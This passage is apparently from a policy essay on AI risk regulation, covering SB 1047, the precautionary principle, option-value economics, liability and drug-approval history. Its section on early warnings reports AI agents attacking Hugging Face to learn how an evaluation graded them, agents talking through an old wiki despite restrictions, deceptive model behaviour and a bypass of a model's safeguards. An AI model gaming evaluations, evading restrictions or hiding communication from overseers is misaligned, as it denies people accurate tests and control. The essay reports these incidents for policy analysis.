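These arguments had political consequences in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required the makers of large models to test them for safety and reduce the risks, as Brice (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Casado was among its most forceful opponents. Lofgren and the other members of Congress who wanted stronger scientific evidence wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose it.

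Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but only partly for the sceptics' reasons. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The bill could therefore cover a large model used to write advertising slogans but not a small one used to decide who receives medical care. Newsom also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then asked for the expert report in which Bommasani and colleagues argued for using evidence other than observed harm.

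Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed it felt the government was exceeding its legitimate authority for reasons the scholars found unconvincing. Stronger evidence of danger could satisfy those scholars, but not a company concerned mainly with cost.

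### Risks on every side

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle, which requires proof that a step is safe before anyone takes it, gives no guidance. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids every option. Many critics object instead that the principle is too strict.

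A regulator who allows the release of a model that finds software flaws may help criminals, but forbidding it may leave a hospital with a flaw that the model would have found. If "better safe than sorry" seems to favour one of these choices, Sunstein would suspect that the regulator is looking at only some of the risks.

He offers psychological explanations for this narrow view. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a new technology might do than to the good. They tend to trust nature and distrust human inventions. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. They concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and they overlook the wider effects of a rule.

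These habits can also distort a reactive policy, since legislators who wait for incidents will react to the ones that come easily to mind.

Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to spend money on preventing even an unlikely disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. His objection therefore doesn't apply to the weak version of the principle. It is also only a weak argument against measurement, which creates few risks of its own as long as the testers keep the system contained. It is strongest against a ban whose supporters have never considered what the ban would prevent people from doing.

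### "If and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises how philosophers discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. A typical argument says that if technology could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding it was tantamount to murder. Nordmann accepts that claim, but he noticed that advocates soon dropped the "if" and accused anyone who doubted the research of complicity in murder. People were then debating an imagined future as though it had arrived.

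He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. People who heard it asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, instead of designing an ethics for a flooded country.

Nordmann's contrast separates good arguments about AI from bad ones better than the label "speculative" does. Someone who writes laws for a world controlled by a superintelligent AI has skipped the "if" by assuming that such a world will exist, while someone who tests whether a model can break into a network is investigating the "if". Nordmann also distrusts graphs that extend past progress into the future, and forecasts of AI capabilities deserve the same distrust until someone compares them with what new models can do.

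In 2007 Nordmann listed, as a typical case of "if and then", the claim that more independent machines would force countries to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible. By September 2026 much of the "if" had come true, and AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Because this remedy holds companies responsible rather than machines, an ethicist who had drafted a criminal code for machines in 2007 would probably have wasted the effort.

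### Do future risks distract from present harms?

Nordmann thinks that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote futures have less for current problems. Critics of AI safety research often make the same complaint when they say it distracts from current harms. That complaint covers at least two claims, that the public worries less about these harms and that addressing them gets less money and less of legislators' time.

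In survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. Worrying about one kind of risk therefore does not seem to reduce worry about the other, at least in the short time a survey takes.

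Research funding is limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety researchers concentrate on what models could do, while very little is known about how criminals use them. They also think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic misalignment. The marginal risk test supports them on one point, since the clearest added danger in early 2024 was sexual images, which already had victims.

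It is harder to tell whether speculative risks distract legislators. State legislatures in the United States considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, so the dispute over SB 1047 did not stop work on other subjects, but nobody knows how many more bills would have passed without it. The distraction claim seems weak for public opinion and plausible for research, where funders can check it by looking at how they divide their money.

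### The record of early warnings

People can misjudge a risk by warning of harm that never happens or by dismissing harm that does. Five prominent warnings about AI have had very different outcomes.

| Warning | By late 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 2019.** OpenAI feared that people would use its text generator for fake news, impersonation and spam, and withheld the full version | OpenAI released it nine months later, without having found strong evidence of misuse | False alarm about this model |
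| **Elections, 2024.** Commentators feared that AI fakes would sway the US presidential election | Casado, writing a month after the vote, had not seen one meaningful example | Probably a false alarm about the result |
| **Biological weapons, 2023.** Researchers warned that language models could help people obtain pandemic viruses | Two studies in early 2024 found no significant advantage over the internet; in 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices | Harm unproven; capability arrived faster than experts expected |
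| **Cyberattacks, 2023.** Researchers warned of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure | Models can find and exploit unknown flaws, and AI agents have broken into real companies | Correct about capability; the worst harm has not occurred |
| **Deception, 2019.** Researchers described how a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards | Leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, and agents have evaded restrictions | Partly correct; no catastrophe |

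The example sceptics cite most is GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI initially withheld because it thought the model was dangerous. Casado pointed out in 2024 that much more powerful models had been in use for years with minimal effects on security threats. OpenAI was wrong about the danger, but its precaution did little harm and was easy to reverse, since it released smaller versions first and the largest within the year. A permanent ban would have done far more harm.

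The election warning is harder to judge. The absence of a scandal is some evidence that AI fakes did not decide the result, but no one can rerun an election without them. Casado also had a stake in that conclusion. Even so, people who predicted a visible disaster should accept that it did not happen.

For **biological weapons**, the early sceptics had a good argument. Kapoor and colleagues noted that models could produce accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so could a search engine, and information may not be the main obstacle for an attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But this evidence concerned the models of early 2024. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought it would take years for a model to match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, yet one had already done so by the time the study appeared.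 Matching virologists on a test does not mean that a novice could make a virus, but people who had planned their safeguards around the experts' dates would have been late.

The sceptics' largest error concerned cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low in 2024, and one of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A year later, *AI as Normal Technology* still held that advances in finding flaws tend to help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws, as Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face to try to find out how an evaluation graded them.

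Sceptics can still dispute what such incidents mean. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. That may be true, but an agent has to be fairly capable to exploit such mistakes, and the combination of careless companies and capable agents is worse than either alone.

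The evidence on **deception** supports neither side completely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in April 2025 that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents hid their activity poorly, and that people discovered it while the harm was still fairly small. They expect problems to appear gradually like this, giving companies a chance to respond. Many AI safety researchers are less reassured because they expect agents to become better at concealing their reasoning, in which case people would catch only the clumsy attempts.

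The false alarms in this record came from expecting harm too soon, whereas people expected capabilities in biology and cyberattacks to arrive later than they did. Newer models also exceeded AISI's cyber projections, which fits the same pattern. One possible reason is that a capability appears as soon as a developer trains a suitable model, but harm also requires someone with a motive, an opportunity and a badly defended target. However, five famous cases are not a random sample, so an error rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

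If the pattern is real, assessors who wait for harm may learn about a capability long after it has arrived, but legislators will often be wrong if they treat every new capability as imminent harm.

### Which objections survive?

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread use. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how unevenly AI progresses and therefore how quickly it could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

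The first admission weakens an important part of the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and had not gone through that sequence. Evaluating a system before release therefore does not guarantee that incidents will be prevented, and may even cause one if the developer runs the evaluation carelessly.

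Their other positions have not changed. They think it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage, and call for urgent action, but they want to address specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They expect better control of agents (technical limits on what an agent can do, whatever its aims) to help more than further work on alignment. In July, Narayanan (2026) still considered the normal-technology view correct in *What will be left for us to work on?*, unless there is a break with past trends, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

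Two months after the revision, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test for signs of such a break. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months. Researchers who once objected that the evidence was missing are now collecting it to get early warning of what AI might do.

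The objection that feared AI capabilities are hypothetical no longer holds for cyberattacks and is much weaker for biology than it was in early 2024, but it remains strong for extinction. None of the five cases provides the past events or the theory that a forecaster would need to calculate the risk of extinction, although the incidents of 2026 make one component of that risk, an agent that escapes its developer's control, less hypothetical.

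The record has not weakened Sunstein's objection, because a restriction can do harm even when the danger is real. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards. Techdirt reported that Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both. The general public lost Fable 5, and organisations that Anthropic had vetted lost Mythos 5. Whether the restriction was worthwhile depends on how likely an attack was, how much damage it would have done and what those users would have achieved with the models in the meantime.

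## When is it worth testing first?

Economists who weigh a new technology's expected harm against its benefits also consider how much people can expect to learn before they have to commit. A delay that brings no new information only postpones the same risky decision, but when people can expect to learn more, waiting can be the better choice even for someone who already thinks the benefits outweigh the harm.

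### Option value

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions about developing wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still flood it for a reservoir the next year, but flooding can't be undone. If the government expects to learn more in that year about how much people value the valley, preserving it has an extra benefit, because the government can still use what it learns. A planner who ignores this benefit will flood too many valleys. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

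Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, or option value. According to the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights meets all three conditions if it expects better tests soon. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers usually has less to gain by waiting.

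These early results concern a choice between full development and none. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of them need modifying when people can choose a level in between, as AI companies often can. For example, a company can give a model to 50 testers before offering it to a million customers.

Arrow and Fisher's argument works even for people who do not dislike risk. But it assumes that today's decision affects the future only by removing options, whereas many harms also build up over time. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich studied this kind of harm to see whether economics could support the precautionary principle. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, and the later damage depends on their total exposure. They compared two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects its scientists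 to learn more about it, and asked whether that society should consume less now.

Better information will let people adjust their consumption later, so they have less reason to worry about the future and can consume more today. But their later exposure will also depend on what scientists find. This makes the future more variable, which gives prudent people a reason to consume less today.

The balance depends on the utility function *v*, which describes how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption *c*. Its derivatives give two measures:

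- risk aversion, A = −*v″*/*v′*, which is how strongly people dislike risk
- prudence, P = −*v‴*/*v″*, which is how strongly they want to save when their future becomes riskier.

Expecting to learn more later justifies more caution now if P > 2A. This result holds when the risk is small, when it has only two possible outcomes, or when *v* belongs to a family of functions that economists often use. For other combinations of risk and *v*, more information can make the best decision either more or less cautious.

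In the most common version, *v* = *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to risks proportional to wealth. Then A = γ/*c* and P = (γ+1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether the condition holds. In Gollier and colleagues' simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not reduce their exposure afterwards. With γ = 2, and with people able to reduce their exposure afterwards, better information increased early consumption.

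Precautions can be irreversible too. A factory that installs expensive pollution controls cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the prospect of learning provides only a weak economic basis for early prevention once such effects are taken into account. Their doubts matter most for AI harms that accumulate with use, such as dependence on chatbots. A disaster that a single release could cause is closer to Arrow and Fisher's example of the valley.

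### A worked example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that would bring society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause an irreversible loss of 300. These numbers are invented, and gains and losses of the same size count equally.

Never releasing the system is worth 0. Releasing it now is worth the benefits minus the expected loss:

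20 − 0.1 × 300 = −10.

The company could instead run a perfect test, which costs 1 and delays release by one period. There is a 90% chance that the system passes, and it then brings a benefit of 10 in the remaining period:

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Testing is therefore the best choice. It can be the best choice even when releasing immediately is better than never releasing. If the chance of danger were 5%, releasing now would be worth 20 − 15 = 5, but testing first would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Releasing immediately is better than using the perfect test only if the chance of danger is below about 3.8%.

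Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one raises a false alarm for 10% of safe systems and catches a share *s* of dangerous ones. Three amounts then make up the value of testing:

- safe systems that pass: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1
- dangerous systems that pass: 0.1 × (1 − *s*) × (10 − 300) = −29(1 − *s*)
- the cost of the test: −1.

The total is 7.1 − 29(1 − *s*), which is positive only if *s* is above about 76%. A test that catches 90% of dangerous systems is worth 4.2. One that catches half is worth −7.4, which is better than releasing the system untested but worse than never releasing it. A poor test does harm if it leads people to release a system they would otherwise have withheld, so a developer needs evidence of how often its tests miss dangerous systems.

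The same calculation indicates how strict the test should be. Each additional percentage point of misses means a loss of 0.29, and each additional point of false alarms means a loss of 0.09. A stricter pass mark is worthwhile if it adds no more than about three points of false alarms for each point of misses it removes.

Now suppose a dangerous system causes harm of only 20 per period, and the company can see the harm and withdraw the system after one period. Immediate release is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 in the first period. In the second, there is a 90% chance that the system is safe and stays in use, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 17. The perfect test is still worth 8, so the company should release now and withdraw the system if it causes harm.

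In this version, testing gives up a benefit of 10 and costs 1 to avoid an expected harm of only 2. The harm is now both smaller and reversible, but immediate release now comes out better mainly because the harm is smaller. If nobody could stop the smaller harm, immediate release would still be worth 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 16. If the company could withdraw the system after a first-period loss of 300, immediate release would be worth 10 − 30 + 9 = −11.

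Being able to stop the harm changes the decision when the harm is between 60 and 110 per period. For a harm of 100, immediate release is worth 9 if the company can stop the harm after one period, slightly more than testing. Immediate release is worth 0 if nobody can stop the harm, and 4.5 if the company has only an even chance of noticing it, so testing is better in both cases. A plan to release early and correct mistakes therefore depends on good monitoring, which is hard to take for granted given the gaps in incident records.

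Most of the loss from testing first comes from the delay. The test reduces the payoff by 1, but waiting reduces it by 9, the benefit that safe systems would have brought in the first period. A perfect test that finished before the planned release date would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. That would raise the value of testing from 8 to 17 in the dangerous case and make testing as good as immediate release in the mild case. Developers therefore have a good reason to test during training, if the results are reliable.

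### How quickly should society adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply a similar calculation to a whole economy, with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and that some sectors could not switch back.

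The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none will happen. If μ is the probability they assign to a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if one is coming, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a starting probability of 20% and an expected wait of 20 years. Without a disaster, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is to strike soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology if one does, and how much damage that would do.

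In the paper's example, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

Faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Faster growth also increases the damage, and it puts more of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

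These 40 to 60 years are an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so it has the same weaknesses as such estimates. They also assume that confidence in the technology's safety grows with every year without a disaster, even as the technology becomes more capable. But the safety of earlier models may not be good evidence that more capable ones are safe.

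They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the extent of adoption. With no adoption, nobody learns whether AI is harmful, so delaying adoption also delays finding out.

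The mild version of the worked example is a case of Gans's model. If *p* is the probability of danger, immediate release has an expected value of 20 − 30*p*. The first period has a negative expected value when *p* is above 50%, but release is still better than never releasing until *p* reaches 67%. When *p* is between 50% and 67%, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether release will be worthwhile in the second. A perfect test would be better than immediate release if *p* were above 55%, but Gans's argument concerns harms for which no such test exists.

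When people learn about AI by using it but cannot reverse adoption, optimists, who expect more good than harm, should adopt it more slowly, because early adopters could not stop using it if it proved harmful. Pessimists, who would otherwise avoid AI, may want to try it on a small scale to learn more. If researchers can learn in a laboratory instead, nobody needs to adopt AI to learn about it. Optimists should still delay irreversible adoption, but the chance to learn gives them no reason to delay reversible adoption.

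Before any customer has used a model, testers can find out whether it breaks into networks, but they cannot learn in a laboratory how it will change schools. Gans points out that generative AI could at first make students' work harder to assess and reduce their motivation, but later give them personal tutoring. A short trial might reveal only the harm and lead a regulator to block a useful product. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, identifies the costs of misinformation and the replacement of workers as other effects that are hard to assess without real use.

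Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest for social effects that appear gradually and are reversible. It does not justify releasing a model to discover a capability that a laboratory test could have found. Gans also considers better laboratory tests a promising policy because they may be the cheapest way to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends a middle course between a pause and full release, with more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

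### Compulsory trials

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its system. Greater novelty makes the system more useful but its harm to other people more uncertain. The developer also decides whether to run a trial first by releasing the system to a small group, which shows exactly how harmful it is. Because the developer ignores most of the harm to others, it has too little reason to run trials and builds systems that are too risky.

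Requiring official approval does not fully solve this problem, because the developer still has an incentive to build overly risky systems. Making the developer pay for all the harm solves it if the developer can afford to pay. Many companies could not pay for a catastrophe, and the law usually protects their owners' other assets. The best practical policy in this version combines compulsory trials with liability. If trials are cheap, this combination comes close to the ideal result even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm.

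The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) revises the model and reaches a different conclusion. It assumes that developers are more optimistic about their systems than the rest of society. Liability then fails even if developers can pay for the harm, because they don't expect to have to. Suppose the developer in the worked example puts the chance of danger at 2% instead of 10%. It expects immediate release to be worth 20 − 0.02 × 300 = 14, even after paying for all the harm, and testing to be worth only 8.8, so it would release the system untested and believe that this was right.

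A tax on expected harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. In the new model, the regulator instead limits the number of users, then decides whether to approve or withdraw the system. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful evidence but exposes more people to harm. If the expected harm is low enough at the start, the regulator allows full release without a trial.

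Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a company limiting use in order to learn. Their argument for trials no longer holds if even the first release is irreversible, because nobody could act on what a trial revealed. In that case, the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

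The models reach different conclusions largely because of the following assumptions.

| Model | How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI | Not in every sector | Adopt gradually if potential damage is large |
| Gans | More use produces more evidence | Depends on the version | Adopt quickly if adoption is reversible and AI is not too likely to be harmful |
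| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 | A small trial reveals the harm exactly | Yes, after the trial | Require trials and hold developers liable |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 | A larger trial is more likely to produce evidence, but some doubt remains | Yes, after the trial | Require trials when the expected harm is high, then decide on approval |

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that restricting particular sectors can help. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt it first. A social media platform, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A regulator could let safer sectors decide for themselves when to adopt the technology and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk of a disaster has fallen.

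### Safety rules or liability?

Compulsory trials apply before harm and liability applies afterwards. The legal economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that help a government choose between them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in its final form in 1984, asks:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
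- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- how much each approach costs to administer.

Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the worked example has assets of only 50. If it released the system immediately, it would expect to pay 0.1 × 50 = 5 in damages, so immediate release would be worth 15 to it and testing first only 8. Liability would lead it to test only if its assets exceeded 120.

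A company also has less reason to be careful if victims cannot identify it. Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that courts could in principle correct this with higher damages. If victims successfully sue only a quarter of the time, the company should pay four times the harm whenever they do. Raising damages is useless, however, if the company cannot pay even for the harm itself.

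Liability costs little to administer until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

The four conditions lead to different answers for a routine error, such as an airline's chatbot wrongly promising a customer a $400 refund, and for a mass-casualty event, such as a terrorist using a model's advice to spread a deadly virus.

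| Condition | Chatbot error | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The airline knows its chatbot and its refund policy better than a regulator does | The developer knows the model; a government may know more about viruses and terrorists |
| Ability to pay | The airline can easily pay $400 | The harm could exceed the value of the company |
| Chance of a lawsuit | The customer knows whom to blame and can save the conversation, but may not bother to sue | Investigators may never trace the attack to the model |
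| Administrative cost | Checking every chatbot in advance would cost far more than most errors | Testing a few frontier models is cheap compared with the possible harm |
| Better main approach | Liability | Safety rules in advance |

Liability is imperfect even for the refund. Shavell notes that people do not sue when a lawsuit would cost more than they lost, even if a trivial precaution would have prevented the loss. An airline whose chatbot costs 10,000 customers $400 each might never face a claim, so customers would need a cheap complaints procedure or a consumer agency to act for them.

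The case for advance rules is stronger for the virus, but a regulator may not know enough about a new model to write a good safety rule. If the developer knows more, the government can require it to run tests and share the results, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues want from process regulation.

A government can require testing before deployment and also hold developers liable for harm. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits do not always make companies pay. For a frontier developer, rules could set minimum tests for catastrophic capabilities, and liability could give it a reason to address dangers the rules miss.

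The form of liability can also affect how many risky systems a company releases. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Both can encourage careful testing, but a careful company that faces only a negligence rule does not pay for harm that happens despite its care. It may therefore release too many risky systems, even if it tests each one properly.

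### What the models leave out

Guerreiro and colleagues assume only one developer. Suppose instead that two companies have built the same dangerous system, and whichever releases it first wins the whole market. A company that stops to test pays 1 and earns nothing if its rival releases first, and society still loses 300. So each company may release immediately even if both would prefer to wait.

A compulsory test for both would remove this pressure within one country, but foreign competitors could still exert it. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential when harm crosses borders. Competition can also leave a regulator with no good alternative design after harm appears. Gans warns that market pressure may concentrate research on a few designs, and suggests public funding for others that might prove safer.

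The models also assume that the regulator is well-intentioned and fairly knowledgeable. In practice, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge, dominant companies may shape the rules in their own favor, and the cost of compliance could discourage innovation. A regulator that can block a release also tends to hear more about the harm it failed to prevent than about the benefits it delayed.

The probabilities may be unknown. The worked example assumes a 10% chance of danger, but if the chance is below 3.8%, immediate release is the better choice. Suppose experts disagreed about that chance as much as they did about extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median expert, at 3%, would release the system immediately, while the most worried quarter, at 12% or more, would test it first.

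Even so, one of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. If the true chance is 0.25%, testing first yields about 10 less value than immediate release. If it is 12%, immediate release yields about 24 less than testing. Someone who cannot choose between the estimates and wants to avoid the larger mistake would test. If the loss were 150 instead of 300, that person would release the system without testing.

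Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich count it among the effects that may justify early prevention. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic companies from foreign competition.

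## What do other technologies show about timing?

Economic models can show when testing first is worthwhile, but not how often people act sensibly on what they know. Older technologies such as medicines, reactors and aircraft provide some evidence about that. In several cases someone knew about a danger long before anyone acted, and in a few the feared harm never happened.

### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The law did not require companies to test drugs for toxicity before selling them. OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* says a simple animal test would have revealed the danger, and the medical literature already showed the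 solvent could damage the kidneys. Politicians also knew the law was out of date. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that they had settled most of their disagreements about a new one, but it had stalled in Congress. Congress passed it after the deaths, and from 1938 companies had to prove a drug was safe before selling it.

Waiting did produce a better law, but 105 people died to teach Congress something that a few laboratory animals could have shown.

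The danger of thalidomide was harder to find. This sedative, on sale in West Germany from 1957, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it for sale in the United States because she thought the company had not tested it properly. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the deformities to the drug. Her delay let the FDA learn about the harm before making a final decision, but only because patients in other countries were taking the drug.

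Americans were not fully protected from thalidomide, because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

Congress tightened the law in 1962. From then on, the FDA supervised trials on people, had no deadline for its decisions, and required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement came from a Senate inquiry into expensive drugs of doubtful value and had little to do with thalidomide. But Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that it would have become law without the thalidomide scandal.

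The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 rules. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to it than people are, so tests on the usual animals could have missed the harm. Researchers would have had to think of testing it on pregnant animals of a sensitive species, whereas almost any test would have shown that sulfanilamide's solvent was toxic.

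### What drug testing costs

In 1958 the drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 430 pages about a new drug. Ten years later, its application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages.

Peltzman tried to estimate how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced about 41 drugs with new chemical formulas a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that related the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in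 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Losing 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have worked. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but Peltzman found little sign of this. In Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because companies competed less. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

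At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had stayed stable. Peltzman's equation already accounted for the earlier decline, though it used only 15 years of data. He thought the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. The senators had a better objection, that sales reflect a drug's worth only if doctors prescribe well. Mulligan, who is sympathetic to Peltzman, agrees in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) that the value of the missing drugs was probably the hardest thing to estimate.

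The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more concrete case by comparing the drugs available in each country. He concluded that American patients had lost more from caution than they had gained. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and it later withdrew its claim that Americans were missing nothing. One of the missing heart drugs, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell's argument didn't depend on practolol alone, but the case shows that going without a drug can look like a loss for years before the drug's harms appear.

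Peltzman's estimate of 5–10% measures the cost of making drug companies prove that their products work, not the cost of the safety tests that Congress had required since 1938. A law that made AI developers prove their products useful would resemble the one he criticised much more than a law that made them check for dangerous capabilities would.

Regulators can also set a standard for approval that is too strict or too lenient. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the chance that would do patients the least harm, counting both ineffective drugs approved and effective drugs rejected. It was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

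An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the difference. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that fails, but a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. By the same calculation, trials should be larger when more patients will be affected. The results depend on estimates of how much harm each disease and each drug's side effects do, but under any plausible estimates a single pass mark will be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. A single pass mark for every AI risk would likewise be too strict for some risks and too lenient for others.

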